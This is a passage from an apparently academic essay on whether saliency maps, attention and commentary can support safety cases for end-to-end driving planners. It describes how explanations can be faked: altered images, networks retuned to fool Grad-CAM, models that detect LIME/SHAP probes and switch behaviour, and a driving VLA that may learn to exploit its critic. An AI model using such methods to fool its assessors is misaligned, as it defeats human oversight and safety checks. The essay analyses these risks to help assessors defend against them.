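Ye, Lv and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Explain While Planning*, come closer to a closed-loop test, but with a different kind of explanation. Their planner has an extra output, trained to estimate how much pressure each of six driving rules puts on the planned path to change. In closed-loop simulations, where the planner's choices affected what happened next, 2.37% of frames in one test set preceded a collision within two seconds. Frames in the top tenth for estimated collision pressure were about 1.6 times as likely as the average frame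 to precede one. Ye and colleagues also report a precision-recall score of 0.514, which is too high to fit that ratio if both figures describe the same pool of frames. The result therefore gives only modest support to the idea that explanations can predict trouble in closed-loop driving, and it doesn't support using saliency maps to do so.

### Why most alarms would be false

An AUROC of 0.77 sounds more useful than it is when dangerous plans are rare. If the risk scores of safe and dangerous plans follow bell curves of equal width, a developer could set the alarm to catch about 70% of dangerous plans and leave about 70% of safe ones alone. In an invented set of 10,000 scenes where 1% of plans are dangerous, the results would be:

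| | Dangerous plan | Safe plan | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alarm | 70 | 2,970 | 3,040 |
| No alarm | 30 | 6,930 | 6,960 |

Only 70 of 3,040 alarms, or 2.3%, are true. If dangerous plans were one in a million, about one alarm in 430,000 would be true.

Flagging scenes this way would still help a developer choose which ones to review. A developer who reviewed the 3,040 flagged scenes would find 70 dangerous plans, compared with about 30 in the same number of random scenes. Yang and colleagues found a larger gain in identifying the tenth of held-out samples where the planned path was furthest from the recorded one. The tenth that their method ranked as riskiest contained 40% to 42% of these samples, compared with 10% by chance.

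A developer could also monitor the share of scenes that set off the alarm after release. If it rose from 30% to 36% in weekly samples of 1,000 independent scenes, chance would be unlikely to explain the increase, even though very few of the individual alarms are true. Engineers could then look for a cause, such as new roadworks or a software update. At the speeds Yang and colleagues report, computing 1,000 maps would take about two days for GenAD and 15 for UniAD, so this monitoring should use recorded data rather than run in the car.

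The alarm could not safely control the brakes, even if it were fast enough, because it would go off in about 30% of safe scenes. A developer also could not cite the absence of an alarm as evidence that a scene is safe, because in the invented example 0.43% of the scenes without an alarm still have dangerous plans, compared with 1% of all scenes. Yang and colleagues warn against treating their scores as safety certification and recommend pairing them with closed-loop tests and scenario-based checks.

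## Whether explanations can be made to look right

An explanation that looks right is weaker evidence of safety the more often flawed networks also produce one. Developers preparing a safety case want their explanations to look right, which can make such explanations more common among flawed networks. Someone may deliberately deceive the assessor, a developer may pick the most convincing of several explanations, or training may reward explanations for looking convincing.

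### Altering the images

Ghorbani, Abid and Zou (2017), in *Interpretation of Neural Networks is Fragile*, made changes to photographs that were too small for a person to notice but that altered the saliency map without changing the network's answer. In a picture of a trailer truck, they moved the map's high scores to a cloud above the truck. They tested plain gradients, integrated gradients and DeepLIFT on 512 photographs, and the maps from integrated gradients were the hardest to alter.

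A small change δ to the pixels changes the output S by about ∇S · δ and the gradient map by about Hδ, where H is the matrix of second derivatives of S. An image has so many pixels that an attacker can usually find a δ that barely changes S but greatly changes the map. As Ghorbani and colleagues point out, the gradient map is correct for both images, because the network's sensitivity differs between them. An engineer therefore can't rely on the map for one scene to draw conclusions about similar scenes.

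An attacker can also choose the new map. Dombrowski, Alber and colleagues (2019), in *Explanations can be manipulated and geometry is to blame*, searched for an altered image x′ that minimises

‖h(x′) − h\*‖² + γ‖g(x′) − g(x)‖²

where h is the saliency map, h\* is the map the attacker wants, g is the network's output and γ sets how strictly the output must stay the same. They gave a picture of a dog the map of a cat, and made another map spell out a message that someone had manipulated it. The attack worked on six explanation methods and four network designs.

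Both attacks need the network's gradients and control of the images, which a developer has. But the developer would have to submit doctored recordings, and an assessor who computed the maps from the original recordings would not see the false maps.

Maps can also change without an attacker. When Ghorbani and colleagues added random noise of the same strength, fewer than 30% of the 1,000 highest-scoring pixels remained in the top 1,000, although the map mostly kept its broad shape. Sensor noise might similarly change the fine detail of a driving network's map from one frame to the next.

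### Altering the network

A developer can also retrain the network instead of altering the images. In *Fooling Neural Network Interpretations via Adversarial Model Manipulation*, Heo, Joo and Moon (2019) took trained image classifiers and continued training them with an extra penalty, which was smallest when the saliency map showed what the researchers wanted. In one version, they moved Grad-CAM's high scores to the edges of the picture. By their criterion, this succeeded on 82% to 97% of 10,000 new images, depending on the network, and accuracy fell by less than two percentage points.

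The tuned networks still relied on much the same parts of the image as before. Heo and colleagues checked this on one network by removing pixels in order of their scores. Removing the regions that the original map highlighted had a large effect, while removing those that the new map highlighted had less effect than removing pixels at random. Grad-CAM passed the weight and label tests, so passing them does not protect a method against this kind of tuning.

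*Fairwashing Explanations with Off-Manifold Detergent* (2020) gives a theoretical reason why this is possible. Realistic inputs occupy a small part of the space of all possible inputs, and a network's output on them leaves its slopes in other directions free. Suppose the pedestrian and the painted stripes are equally visible in every recorded scene, so that p = s, and a flawed planner's braking signal is simply s. A developer could change the signal to

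S(p, s) = s + w × (p − s)

where w is 1 when p and s are equal and falls smoothly to 0 by the time they differ by 0.01. In every recorded scene p − s is zero, so the car brakes exactly as before. But the gradient now gives the pedestrian a score of 1 and the stripes a score of 0. If engineers erase the pedestrian, w is 0 and the signal is still s, so the car still brakes for the stripes.

Erasing the pedestrian exposes this trick, but other tricks can defeat tests that edit the input. LIME and SHAP both explain a prediction by running the model on many altered copies of the input. Slack, Hilgard and colleagues (2019), in *Fooling LIME and SHAP*, trained a detector to tell the altered copies from real data, and used it to switch between two classifiers:

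e(x) = f(x) if x looks like real data, and ψ(x) otherwise

Slack and colleagues combined two models for predicting whether criminal defendants would reoffend. One used only race, and the other used an innocuous feature. The combined model discriminated by race on real defendants' records, yet they report that standard versions of LIME and SHAP did not flag race as important for any test case.

In driving, the same approach could defeat any test that masks parts of a camera image, since grey patches are probably easy to detect. Volkswagen did something similar when it programmed diesel cars to detect emissions tests and pollute less during them.

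| Manipulation | What it requires | What recomputing the explanation would do |
|---|---|---|
| Altered images (Ghorbani and colleagues; Dombrowski and colleagues) | The network's gradients and control of the images | Expose it, if the assessor has the original recordings |
| Retuned network (Heo and colleagues) | The weights and the means to train them | Reproduce the misleading map |
| Switching between models (Slack and colleagues) | Control of the submitted model and a sample of real data | Reproduce the misleading explanation |

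A developer has everything listed in the middle column. But none of these experiments used a driving network, and apparently no published case shows a driving developer doing any of this. A developer willing to do it could also falsify test records, which assessors have to guard against anyway. But falsified records contain false statements that a whistleblower or an audit could expose, whereas a developer who retuned the network could report every map accurately in the safety case.

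### Choosing the best-looking explanation

Selection is probably the more common problem, because it doesn't require any dishonesty. Engineers who try several saliency methods may sincerely conclude that the one that gives clean maps centred on pedestrians is the one that works.

Return to the better of the two invented methods from the start, whose maps look right for 90% of sound networks and 10% of flawed ones. Suppose a developer has k such methods, which err independently, and reports only the best map. The chance that a flawed network gets at least one right-looking map is

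1 − 0.9^k

| Methods tried | Chance that a flawed network gets a right-looking map | Likelihood ratio | Probability that the network is sound, from even odds |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 9 | 90% |
| 5 | 41% | 2.4 | 71% |
| 10 | 65% | 1.5 | 61% |
| 20 | 88% | 1.1 | 53% |

Trying four explanation methods with five settings each makes 20 attempts. The methods share much of their mathematics, so their errors overlap, and the chance that at least one attempt gives a wrong explanation that looks right rises more slowly than it would if the errors were independent. If all the methods erred on the same networks, trying more of them would not raise that chance.

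The assessor needs the full list of attempts. Suppose the developer tried five methods and only one map looked right. An assessor who sees only that map, and assumes it was the only attempt, goes from even odds to 90% confidence that the network is sound. An assessor who sees all five should conclude that the network is very likely flawed, because a flawed network would produce one success in five about 700 times as often as a sound one.

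Explanations depend on a method's settings as well as on the method itself. *Data geometry preserves prediction but reshapes explanation* (2026), which is not about driving, finds that changing the mathematical measure of distance can change a classifier's explanations even when its performance stays similar, and recommends that researchers report which measure they use. For saliency maps, comparable settings include the baseline image, the layer and the amount of smoothing.

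The choice of scenes gives a developer even more room to select favourable maps. If a flawed network's maps look right in only 5% of 500 recorded scenes, the developer still has 25 scenes to present in an appendix. A single five-second approach to a crossing, recorded at ten frames a second, provides 50 maps to choose from.

A developer who fixes one explanation method, applies it once to each of ten networks and keeps a network whose map looks right has not weakened the evidence, because each network had only one chance to pass. The evidence is weaker if the developer keeps adjusting a network until it passes, because the adjustments may remove only the flaws that the map reveals. The problem is much greater if the developer trains a network directly on how its explanations look.

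### Training CIL++ towards readable attention

CIL++ is an end-to-end driving network that turns three camera views, the car's speed and a navigation command into steering and acceleration. Porres, Xiao and colleagues (2024), in *Guiding Attention in End-to-End Driving Models*, report that its activation maps were "far from human-readable" even when it drove perfectly. They therefore added a term to the training loss:

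L = L_action + 10 × L_attention

The action term measures how much the network's steering and acceleration differ from an expert's. The attention term measures how much the attention in the last of four attention layers differs from a mask that marks nearby vehicles, pedestrians, traffic signs, lane markings and road borders. The network needs the masks only during training.

The maps became much easier to read, and the driving improved. With 14 hours of training data, the share of routes the network completed in a simulated town it had not trained on rose from 41% to 79%. With 55 hours and a harder test, the share rose only from 70% to 73%, although the car also committed fewer infractions.

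The extra term nearly doubled the completion rate, so it must have changed how the network drives, not only how its attention map looks. But the masks also taught the network where the road users and lane markings are, which could improve its driving even if its attention map is not faithful. By the last layer, information from the stripes may already have moved to the pedestrian's position, so high attention there does not necessarily mean that the pedestrian matters.

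The training target is also a poor model of a faithful explanation. It marks every pedestrian within range, including one walking away from the road whom a good driver would ignore. A network that matched the target perfectly would produce the same map whether it was about to brake or accelerate.

Training of this kind can therefore improve a network while making its map less informative. Suppose the training raises the share of sound networks from 50% to 70%, and that the map then looks right for 99% of sound networks and 95% of flawed ones. An assessor who sees a right-looking map should be about 71% confident that the network is sound. Knowing only that the network had this training, the assessor should already be 70% confident, so the map adds about one percentage point.

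Porres and colleagues do not report testing whether the attended regions determine the action. Engineers could check by running the object-removal test described for trajectory planners on networks trained with and without the attention term. If the term makes the attention maps more faithful, the ranking of objects by attention should match their ranking by effect on the action more closely in the networks trained with it. The scenes should include pedestrians who are irrelevant to the driving decision, because a map that merely copies the masks would highlight them too.

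### Training a driving VLA on a critic of consistency

Foutter and colleagues did something similar with commentary. They trained a critic, Pinocchio, to run the consistency checks from their formal argument on a driving VLA's output. They then trained the planner by reinforcement learning, rewarding accurate trajectories, the critic's approval and correct formatting.

On about 20,000 German scenes, Gemini rated 61.4% of the planner's outputs consistent, compared with 57.5% for a version rewarded for matching reference explanations and 43.4% for a version rewarded only for accurate trajectories. The planner's average trajectory error was about 4% larger than that of the trajectory-only version.

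Gemini also labelled the critic's training data, so a planner that learned to exploit Gemini's mistakes would have scored well in the final comparison. In a sample of 100 outputs collected before the planner was trained against the critic, Gemini agreed with the majority of four human annotators on 87% to 95% of judgements, depending on the link. Agreement could be lower on outputs from after that training, because the planner has had thousands of chances to learn what the critic accepts.

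The critic-trained planner improved on the version trained on reference explanations mainly because its text and trajectory agreed better. It did worse on whether the scene description fitted the image, at 69.2% against 76.9%. Consistency does not guarantee faithfulness, so the trajectory may now follow the text more closely, or the text may only be a better description of a trajectory the network would have chosen anyway.

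The 66 scenes with inserted hazards might have helped to decide between these, because they called for a change in both text and path. The critic-trained planner responded appropriately and coherently in about five of them (7.6%), compared with about three (4.6%) for Alpamayo-1.5. Its trajectory alone was appropriate in about 21 scenes (31.8%), compared with about 16 (24.2%) for the version trained only on trajectories. The first difference could easily be chance, and the second is also too small to settle much.

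A better test would be to edit the text while holding the images fixed, as Manalu and colleagues did with other models. If training with the critic made the planner's driving depend more on the text, replacing "keep speed" with "yield" should slow the critic-trained planner more than the version trained on trajectories alone. If consistency has risen but the response to edits has not, the text has only become a better description of what the planner does. Foutter and colleagues define faithfulness by this kind of intervention but do not report applying it to the trained planner.

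One of their comparison versions came close to training on the test itself. It earned a reward when swapping in text for a different manoeuvre lowered the probability that the planner gave to its original path. Its outputs were consistent 43.9% of the time, almost the same as with trajectory rewards alone, so rewarding dependence on the text did little to improve consistency. The reward also may not have taught the planner to follow new text correctly, because it only required the original path to become less likely.

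### Countermeasures and their limits

Fixing the methods, settings and scenes in advance removes most of the developer's opportunity to select maps that look right. The developer would record these choices, and the criteria for a map to look right, before computing any maps for the network under assessment. This doesn't help if the developer has already tried out the choices privately on a nearly identical network. It is safer for the assessor to draw the scenes at random after the developer has frozen the weights.

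Recomputing the explanations guards against altered images, outdated weights and omitted failures. It requires access to the weights and a way to confirm that the car runs the same ones, such as a cryptographic hash of the file. It does not guard against a network that someone has tuned to produce the desired explanation.

Using a second explanation method that the developer did not expect can help detect a manipulated explanation. When Heo and colleagues tuned one network to fool Grad-CAM, gradient maps were almost unaffected, but in another network the same tuning also fooled 92% of the gradient maps. Maps averaged over many noisy copies of the image are harder to manipulate. Producing convincing false ones lowered the network's accuracy by around ten percentage points (counting it as correct if any of its top five answers was right), which an assessor would probably notice.

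Technical defences against altered images also exist. Dombrowski and colleagues recovered the original maps by smoothing the network's sharp changes of slope before computing the explanation, though they note that an attacker who knows about the smoothing could target the smoothed maps. In an experiment with handwritten digits, *Certifiably Robust Interpretation in Deep Learning* (2019) made maps more stable by training the network on altered images. *SHLIME* (2025) proposes a defence against the attack on LIME and SHAP.

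Held-out intervention tests are the strongest check because they measure what the network does when a supposed cause is removed. They exposed the tuned classifiers, and they could show whether readable attention or consistent commentary has any causal basis. The interventions need to be held out because a developer who trains on them can produce a network that passes those tests and fails others. The assessor should therefore keep the scenes private and change them between assessments.

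A network that responds differently to edited images could still pass. The assessor can avoid editing by staging the scene on a track, with and without a pedestrian and with and without painted stripes, and recording the car's speed in each case. This is slow, so it can cover only a few of the explanations in a safety case. A network could also respond to features of the track, so some runs should take place at ordinary crossings on closed public roads.

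## Whether engineers and assessors trust plausible explanations too much

An assessor who insists on randomly drawn scenes and recomputed maps can still read too much into the results. Most of the experiments below date from 2018 to 2022, and they concern dog breeds, incomes and apartment prices, not driving. The user studies of driving explanations that Omeiza and Kunze describe mostly measure qualities such as trust.

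A display that reads "slowing for a pedestrian" serves its purpose if it calms the passenger, but an assessor needs explanations that raise confidence in sound networks and lower it in flawed ones. A study that finds higher trust without checking whether the network was sound therefore provides little evidence about an assessor's judgement.

### From a heat map to a cause

Suppose a reviewer is reading a safety case and reaches the crossing scene. The planner slowed, and the saliency map is bright red over the pedestrian. The reviewer might reason as follows:

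1. A good driver would slow for this pedestrian.
2. The map shows that the pedestrian influenced the planner.
3. The planner therefore slowed because of the pedestrian.

The first step is true, but it concerns drivers, not this network. The second is true only if the map is faithful, and the red area may also cover the stripes between the pedestrian's feet. Even if both are true, the third doesn't follow, because the pedestrian may have had some influence on a planner that would have slowed anyway.

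The reviewer has not asked what map a flawed network would have produced. With the weaker of the two hypothetical methods introduced at the start, a map that looks right should raise the reviewer's confidence that the network is sound from 50% to only 53%. A reviewer who mistakes this method for the better one will become 90% confident.

Reviewers can also make a good method less informative by excusing maps that look wrong. Suppose the better method produces maps that look right for 90% of sound networks and 10% of flawed ones, but the reviewer dismisses half of the wrong-looking maps as noise. The reviewer then accepts the maps of 95% of sound networks and 55% of flawed ones. The likelihood ratio falls from 9 to 1.7, so the reviewer's acceptance should raise a 50% probability that a network is sound to only 63%. Developers who validate an explanation method therefore need to test it together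 with the people who will read its maps.

### Testers who judged by the labels

In *Debugging Tests for Model Explanations*, Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2020) gave 54 people a task fairly close to an assessor's. They recruited the participants through a university mailing list and asked them to act as quality testers for a company that sells animal classifiers. More than 80% had some experience of machine learning. The participants saw pictures of dogs with a network's predicted breeds and saliency maps, and rated whether the network was ready to sell, from 1 (definitely not) to 5 (definitely).

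One network worked normally. Of three others, one had a scrambled final layer, one had been trained on random labels, and one was tested on breeds that weren't in its training data. Participants firmly rejected these three, but mainly because the predicted breeds were wrong. Another network had been trained on pictures in which each breed always appeared against the same background, such as beagles in a canyon. Participants were much less sure about this network, which could predict the right breed by relying on the background instead of the dog.

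Adebayo and colleagues conclude that people failed to identify defective models from the maps, but the average ratings suggest a more mixed result. With plain gradient maps, the sound network scored 3.9 and the background-reliant network 2.4. With SmoothGrad, which averages gradients over noisy copies of the picture, the scores were 3.8 and 2.0. The background-reliant network scored slightly higher than the sound one only with integrated gradients, at 3.1 against 2.8. However, every participant saw maps, so some may have marked the background-reliant network down because the backgrounds looked odd rather than because of the maps.

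In the later planted-cue experiment by Adebayo and colleagues, the median ratings for the flawed network are more informative beside those for the sound one:

| What participants saw | Sound, not warned | Flawed, not warned | Sound, warned | Flawed, warned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Predictions only | 4 | 4 | 3 | 4 |
| SmoothGrad maps | 4 | 3 | 4 | 3 |
| TCAV concept scores | 4 | 3 | 3 | 2 |
| Influential training pictures | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |

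People who saw SmoothGrad or TCAV explanations gave the flawed network a median rating one point below the sound one, while people who saw only predictions did not. People shown the influential training pictures were neutral about both networks, so the pictures didn't help them tell the two apart. Medians on a five-point scale are a crude measure, so a one-point gap is weak evidence.

These results are worrying for driving because a planner that slows for painted stripes may make no errors that the assessor could notice. The assessor then has to make the kind of judgement that participants found hardest.

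### Data scientists who explained away errors

Professional experience does not remove the problem. For *Interpreting Interpretability* (2020), Kaur, Nori and colleagues interviewed six data scientists about common problems in their work. They then built six such problems into a model that predicted income from census records, or into the questions about it, and watched 11 other data scientists use an interpretability tool to investigate the model. Five used SHAP and six used a generalised additive model, whose computation is visible because it adds up a separate contribution from each feature.

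For one problem, Kaur and colleagues changed the recorded age of 10% of the high earners to 38, the average age in the data. This produced a sharp jump in predicted income at 38. Only four of the 11 participants questioned it. One who saw the jump remarked, "Not sure why, but the explanation clearly shows it... makes sense." Participants found 2.5 of the six problems on average, even though the researchers counted any sign of confusion or suspicion as finding a problem. Participants still rated their understanding of the charts at 5.6 out of 7.

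A survey of 197 people with machine-learning experience tested whether the content of an explanation mattered. About half saw charts with the feature names rearranged, so that the least important features appeared most important. These participants had less confidence in the model but did not rate it significantly less ready for deployment. Across all groups, only 18% gave it a low deployment rating. Fewer than 6% could accurately describe what the scores on any of the charts measured.

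Some participants said they had relied on test performance instead of a chart, which is not always a mistake. But a chart that puts the least important feature first should at least have led people to ask for more tests before deployment. People with more experience gave lower deployment ratings and were less confident that the explanations were reasonable. The second correlation was weak, at −0.17, and Kaur and colleagues had not planned this analysis in advance.

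None of these participants had built the model. Its developers may be even less critical, since *A Comprehensive Review on Financial Explainable AI* (2023) warns that data scientists who have worked on a model for a long time more readily accept explanations that match their beliefs. This is a reason to have someone outside the development team read the maps.

### More detail and fewer corrections

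*Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability* (Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues, 2018) tested whether people correct more of a model's errors when they can see how it works. In four experiments, 3,800 members of the public estimated the prices of New York apartments with help from a linear model. Some saw the model's formula and others saw only its predictions.

The important test was an apartment with one bedroom and three bathrooms. The model added $350,000 for each bathroom, so it priced the apartment far too high. Participants who could see the formula had the information to spot this error, but in the first experiment they corrected the price less than those who could not see it. A second experiment, with prices scaled down to typical American levels, gave the same result.

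In the third experiment, participants wrote down their own estimates for all the apartments before seeing the model, and the difference between the groups disappeared. In the fourth experiment it returned, except among participants who saw a message pointing out the unusual number of bathrooms. Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues suggest that the formula overloaded people with information and made them less likely to notice the odd apartment.

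The formula was the model itself, so it was completely faithful. Rudin's proposal to replace opaque networks with interpretable ones would therefore not remove this risk. However, assessors study a system for weeks rather than minutes, and they have more training than most participants had. The experiments support two precautions that take little effort. Before opening the maps, assessors could write down what they expect the planner to depend on and what would count against it. Developers could also mark unusual scenes, such as crossings with worn paint, so that assessors don't miss them in a long appendix of maps.

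Saliency-style explanations can also make people worse at reasoning about errors. In *How Useful Are the Machine-Generated Interpretations to General Users?* (2020), 150 online workers tried to guess which wrong label a classifier had given an image. Visual explanations lowered average accuracy by roughly 10%.

### When explanations help people catch errors

Hatherley and colleagues report mixed evidence on whether explanations lead people to trust a machine too much. They cite a 2019 study in which explanations with no real content produced similar levels of self-reported trust to genuine ones, and a 2023 study in which explanations sometimes increased automation bias, the tendency to rely on a machine's cues instead of looking carefully. But another 2023 study found that explanations can reduce overreliance in some cases, and the radiologists with saliency maps became better at overruling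 wrong predictions. Hatherley and colleagues say that researchers still need to work out when explanations help.

One likely condition is that the reader can check what the explanation points to. A radiologist can look at a highlighted patch of lung and judge whether it contains a lesion. An assessor can just as easily see that a highlighted patch of road contains a pedestrian, but needs to know whether the planner used the pedestrian in its decision, and even someone skilled at reading street scenes can't tell that by looking.

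Having a definite suspicion also seems to help the reader. In the planted-cue experiment, the only participants who clearly rejected the flawed network were those who knew about possible cues and had a method that tested for a named cue. An assessor who asks whether the planner slows for stripes is in a better position than one who looks through 300 maps for anything strange.

Showing people examples of failure may also help. In *Predictability and Comprehensibility in Post-Hoc XAI Methods* (2023), a user study of LIME and SHAP, participants' scores rose significantly after they saw misclassified examples and counterfactuals. Some participants said the extra material had not made them confident about the model's behaviour, but their scores still improved. People may therefore be poor judges of how much an explanation helps them.

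For the crossing, these findings favour showing the assessor pairs of scenes, with and without the pedestrian, including some in which the planner failed. The assessor would then see the planner's response as well as the map, though most of the benefit may come from the response.

### The Nimrod safety case

Safety engineers knew about confirmation bias, the tendency to look for and favour evidence that supports existing beliefs, long before anyone used saliency maps in safety cases. In September 2006, a Royal Air Force Nimrod caught fire over Afghanistan after refuelling in the air, killing all 14 people on board. Charles Haddon-Cave's official Nimrod Review (2009) found that the aircraft's safety case had missed the danger. The people who prepared it had assumed the aircraft was safe because it had been in service for about 30 years, and had treated the work largely as paperwork.

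In 2011 Nancy Leveson, a safety engineer at MIT, criticised safety cases more generally. She wrote that people who set out to argue that a system is safe tend to collect evidence for that conclusion and overlook evidence against it. She wanted engineers to look for ways the system could be unsafe, as they do in a hazard analysis.

Saliency maps fit easily into the kind of safety case that Leveson criticised. Developers can produce many of them quickly, and a map centred on the pedestrian looks like confirmation to anyone who already believes the planner works. Her objection also applies to test results, since a developer can choose tests the car is likely to pass. But a failed test is harder to explain away than an odd-looking map, because a car that hits a dummy pedestrian has plainly done something wrong.

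Gohar and Lutz (2024), in *CoDefeater*, use the Nimrod crash as an example of what can happen when people only try to prove a claim. The remedy they discuss is to search for defeaters, or reasons to doubt the argument, and write them into the case. Analysts often phrase a defeater as an exception beginning with "unless". For the claim that the planner slows because of the pedestrian, a reviewer could write:

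- Unless it also slows when the pedestrian is missing. The engineers remove the pedestrian and rerun the scene.
- Unless the red area reflects the stripes. They rerun it with a pedestrian on unmarked road.
- Unless flawed planners produce the same map. They compute maps for planners trained to rely on stripes.

Each exception directs attention to a result that could count against the claim. But the same people usually write both the claims and the defeaters, and Gohar and Lutz note that relying on analysts' judgement can reintroduce confirmation bias. They therefore tried having GPT-3.5, a language model, suggest defeaters. They gave it claims from two safety arguments, one for equipment that protects the Large Hadron Collider and one for a drone's battery. Human analysts had written 123 defeaters in total for the two arguments.

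The model fully matched more than half of the analysts' defeaters and partly matched more than a third. For the drone, it also suggested five plausible new ones, including attacks by birds. It did worst on defeaters that questioned an unstated assumption. This is a serious gap here because the reviewer at the crossing wrongly assumes that a high score identifies a cause. Language models have improved greatly since GPT-3.5, so newer ones may do better. The trial only counted the model's defeaters and did not test whether they helped anyone judge a safety case.

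### An experiment with assessors

None of the experiments above gave professional assessors a safety case for a driving system. *Towards Benchmarking the Utility of Explanations for Model Debugging* (2021) describes two designs that such an experiment could use. In one, some people see a faulty model's predictions with explanations and others see the predictions alone. In the other, people choose between two models with similar test scores, only one of which has a fault.

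For driving, researchers could write short safety cases for several planners at marked crossings and plant flaws in most of them. One planner might rely on painted stripes, with maps that reveal this. Another might have the same flaw but maps that look right. Other cases might lack dusk tests or contain maps computed on old weights. A few should have no planted flaws, to show how often assessors object to sound cases. Each case would come in four versions:

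| Version | Contents |
|---|---|
| A | Test results only |
| B | Test results and saliency maps |
| C | Test results and pictures from an edge detector, presented as saliency maps |
| D | Test results, saliency maps and reruns without the pedestrian or the stripes |

Comparing B with A would show whether the maps help. If assessors became as confident with C as with B, they would be responding only to the appearance of the maps. D would show whether reruns correct the mistakes that maps encourage. The researchers would have to tell participants about the false maps afterwards.

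The main score would be the share of planted flaws that assessors found. Suppose they find half of them without maps, and the researchers want an 80% chance of detecting a rise to 60%. By the usual formula for comparing two proportions, the researchers would need about 385 chances to find a flaw in each version. With ten chances per assessor in each version, they would need about 39 assessors. The real number would probably be higher, because results from the same assessor or for the same flaw are not independent.

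The researchers should also report the detection rate for each kind of flaw separately. Maps might raise the share of assessors who notice the reliance on stripes from 20% to 40%, but lower the share who notice the missing dusk tests from 60% to 40% because studying the maps takes time. If both flaws appeared equally often, the total score would not change.

Finally, the assessors should estimate the probability that each planner is sound. If they give each planner in a group a 90% chance of being sound and only 60% are, the assessors are overconfident. If they are more overconfident with maps than without them, the maps have made them trust the planners too much, even if the maps also helped them find more flaws.

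## What an explanation can establish after a crash

A crash investigator wants to know why one car did what it did over a few seconds. An explanation that holds only for that scene can be useful here, though it is a weak basis for a safety case. McDermid and colleagues suggest using counterfactual examples or KernelSHAP, a version of SHAP, to explain the network's output in that scene. They also list explanations of the whole model, because investigators try to prevent future crashes as well as explain the one that happened.

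An investigator has to find the actual cause of a crash, which is difficult. Suppose a car failed to slow for a pedestrian in low sun, and its network is known to perform badly in glare. Glare is a possible cause, but the network may have failed for another reason in this case, so the investigator has to find out what the car would have done without the glare. If either of two conditions, such as the glare and a dark coat, would have hidden the pedestrian on its own, the investigator may have to remove both together, as with two pedestrians crossing side by side.

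### Replaying the decision

For a car with an end-to-end planner, the investigation could go like this:

1. Copy the sensor data, the model's exact version and its random seeds before anything overwrites them.
2. Feed the recorded data to the same model and check that it reproduces the trajectory the car logged.
3. Compute saliency maps, run probes, read any stored commentary and list the suspected causes.
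4. Change one suspected cause in the recording and replay it.
5. Compare the result with the unedited replay, and with edits of similar size to things nobody suspects.

The conclusion depends on steps 2, 4 and 5. If step 2 fails, the investigator may be studying a network that behaves differently from the one in the car. Step 3 only helps the investigator decide what to change, and an experienced engineer could decide that on a hunch.

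Missing data is the simplest reason a replay can fail. A planner that stores information from earlier frames needs those frames, or a copy of its memory at the moment the recording starts. Compressed video may also differ from what the network received, and small differences can change the result when a decision was close.

A replay can also give a different answer from the same data. Some planners choose their output partly at random, so investigators need the seed. Parallel processors may add numbers in a varying order, which slightly changes the result, and sensor messages may reach the planner at slightly different times. Investigators who can't reproduce the logged output exactly can replay the scene many times and compare failure rates. Suppose the planner fails to brake in 60 of 200 replays with the glare and in 6 of 200 without it. If p₁ and p₀ are these two rates, the chance that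 the glare made the difference in a given failure is

1 − p₀ / p₁ = 1 − 0.03 / 0.30 = 90%

This assumes that removing the glare never makes the planner fail in a run where it would otherwise have braked.

A recording also does not change in response to what the car does. If the planner brakes two seconds earlier in the edited replay than the real car did, the later frames show the road from positions the car would not have reached. The replay can therefore show that the planner would have started braking, but not whether the car would still have hit the pedestrian. Estimating that requires a simulation, which needs assumptions about how the pedestrian would have moved.

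### The Tempe reconstruction

On the night of 18 March 2018, an Uber test car struck and killed a woman who was pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona, away from any crosswalk. A human operator was in the driver's seat. The car had a modular system that logged how it classified each object and where it expected the object to go. The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) asked Uber for a playback of the sensor and vehicle data and built a timeline from it. NTSB's *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019) gives these entries for the woman:

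| Seconds before impact | Classification | Predicted path |
|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | Vehicle | None |
| 5.2 | Other | Stationary |
| 4.2 | Vehicle | Stationary |
| 3.9 | Vehicle | Along the lane beside the car |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | Alternates between vehicle and other | Alternates between stationary and along the lane beside the car |
| 2.6 | Bicycle | Stationary |
| 2.5 | Bicycle | Along the lane beside the car |
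| 1.5 | Other | Stationary, partly in the car's path |
| 1.2 | Bicycle | In the car's lane |

Each time the system reclassified the woman, it discarded her tracking history, including the evidence that she was moving across the road. It never classified her as a pedestrian, and its design did not allow for pedestrians crossing away from a crosswalk. When it recognised an emergency 1.2 seconds before impact, it delayed braking for one second. Uber had designed it to do this because of concerns about false alarms.

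The module that predicted paths used the classifications as inputs, so they are not a post-hoc explanation. But the log doesn't show why the classifications kept changing. The investigators could still identify a weakness, which was that the system discarded an object's history when its classification changed. Uber later changed the system to keep that history.

Reuters reported in November 2019 that Uber had rerun the crash data through revised software and told the NTSB that, with that software, the car would have begun braking about four seconds before impact. Uber had made several changes to the software, so the rerun doesn't isolate the effect of any one change.

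Volvo, which built the car, simulated the crash with its own emergency braking turned on. That braking was off whenever Uber's system was driving. Volvo ran 20 variations of the woman's walking speed and direction. The braking avoided the collision in 17 of them and cut the impact speed to below 10 mph in the other three. In the 17, slowing the car gave her time to walk clear, which replaying a fixed recording would not show. The simulation assumed that the sensors worked ideally, so it probably overstates somewhat how well the braking would have worked.

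### If the car had used an end-to-end network

An end-to-end planner would have left the same camera, radar and lidar data, along with a series of planned trajectories. Investigators would have known when it first planned to brake, but they would have had no record of object classifications.

A saliency map could have shown whether the pixels around the woman influenced the planned speed. Low scores for those pixels would be ambiguous, because the planner might have failed to detect her, or might have detected her and predicted that she would stay out of its lane.

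Probes might have produced something closer to the NTSB's table. Engineers could train one to detect pedestrians and another to estimate an object's sideways speed from the planner's internal representation, then run both on every frame. If the speed reading kept dropping to zero, they might suspect that the planner was repeatedly failing to track the pedestrian's movement. But a probe trained mostly on people at crosswalks may be unreliable for someone pushing a bicycle across a dark road. Its readings could fluctuate even if the planner's representation was steady.

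Stored commentary such as "cyclist in next lane, keep speed" would have suggested that the system mistook her for a cyclist travelling with the traffic. This would only be a suspicion to check, because changing the text barely changes the path in most of the driving VLAs that researchers have tested.

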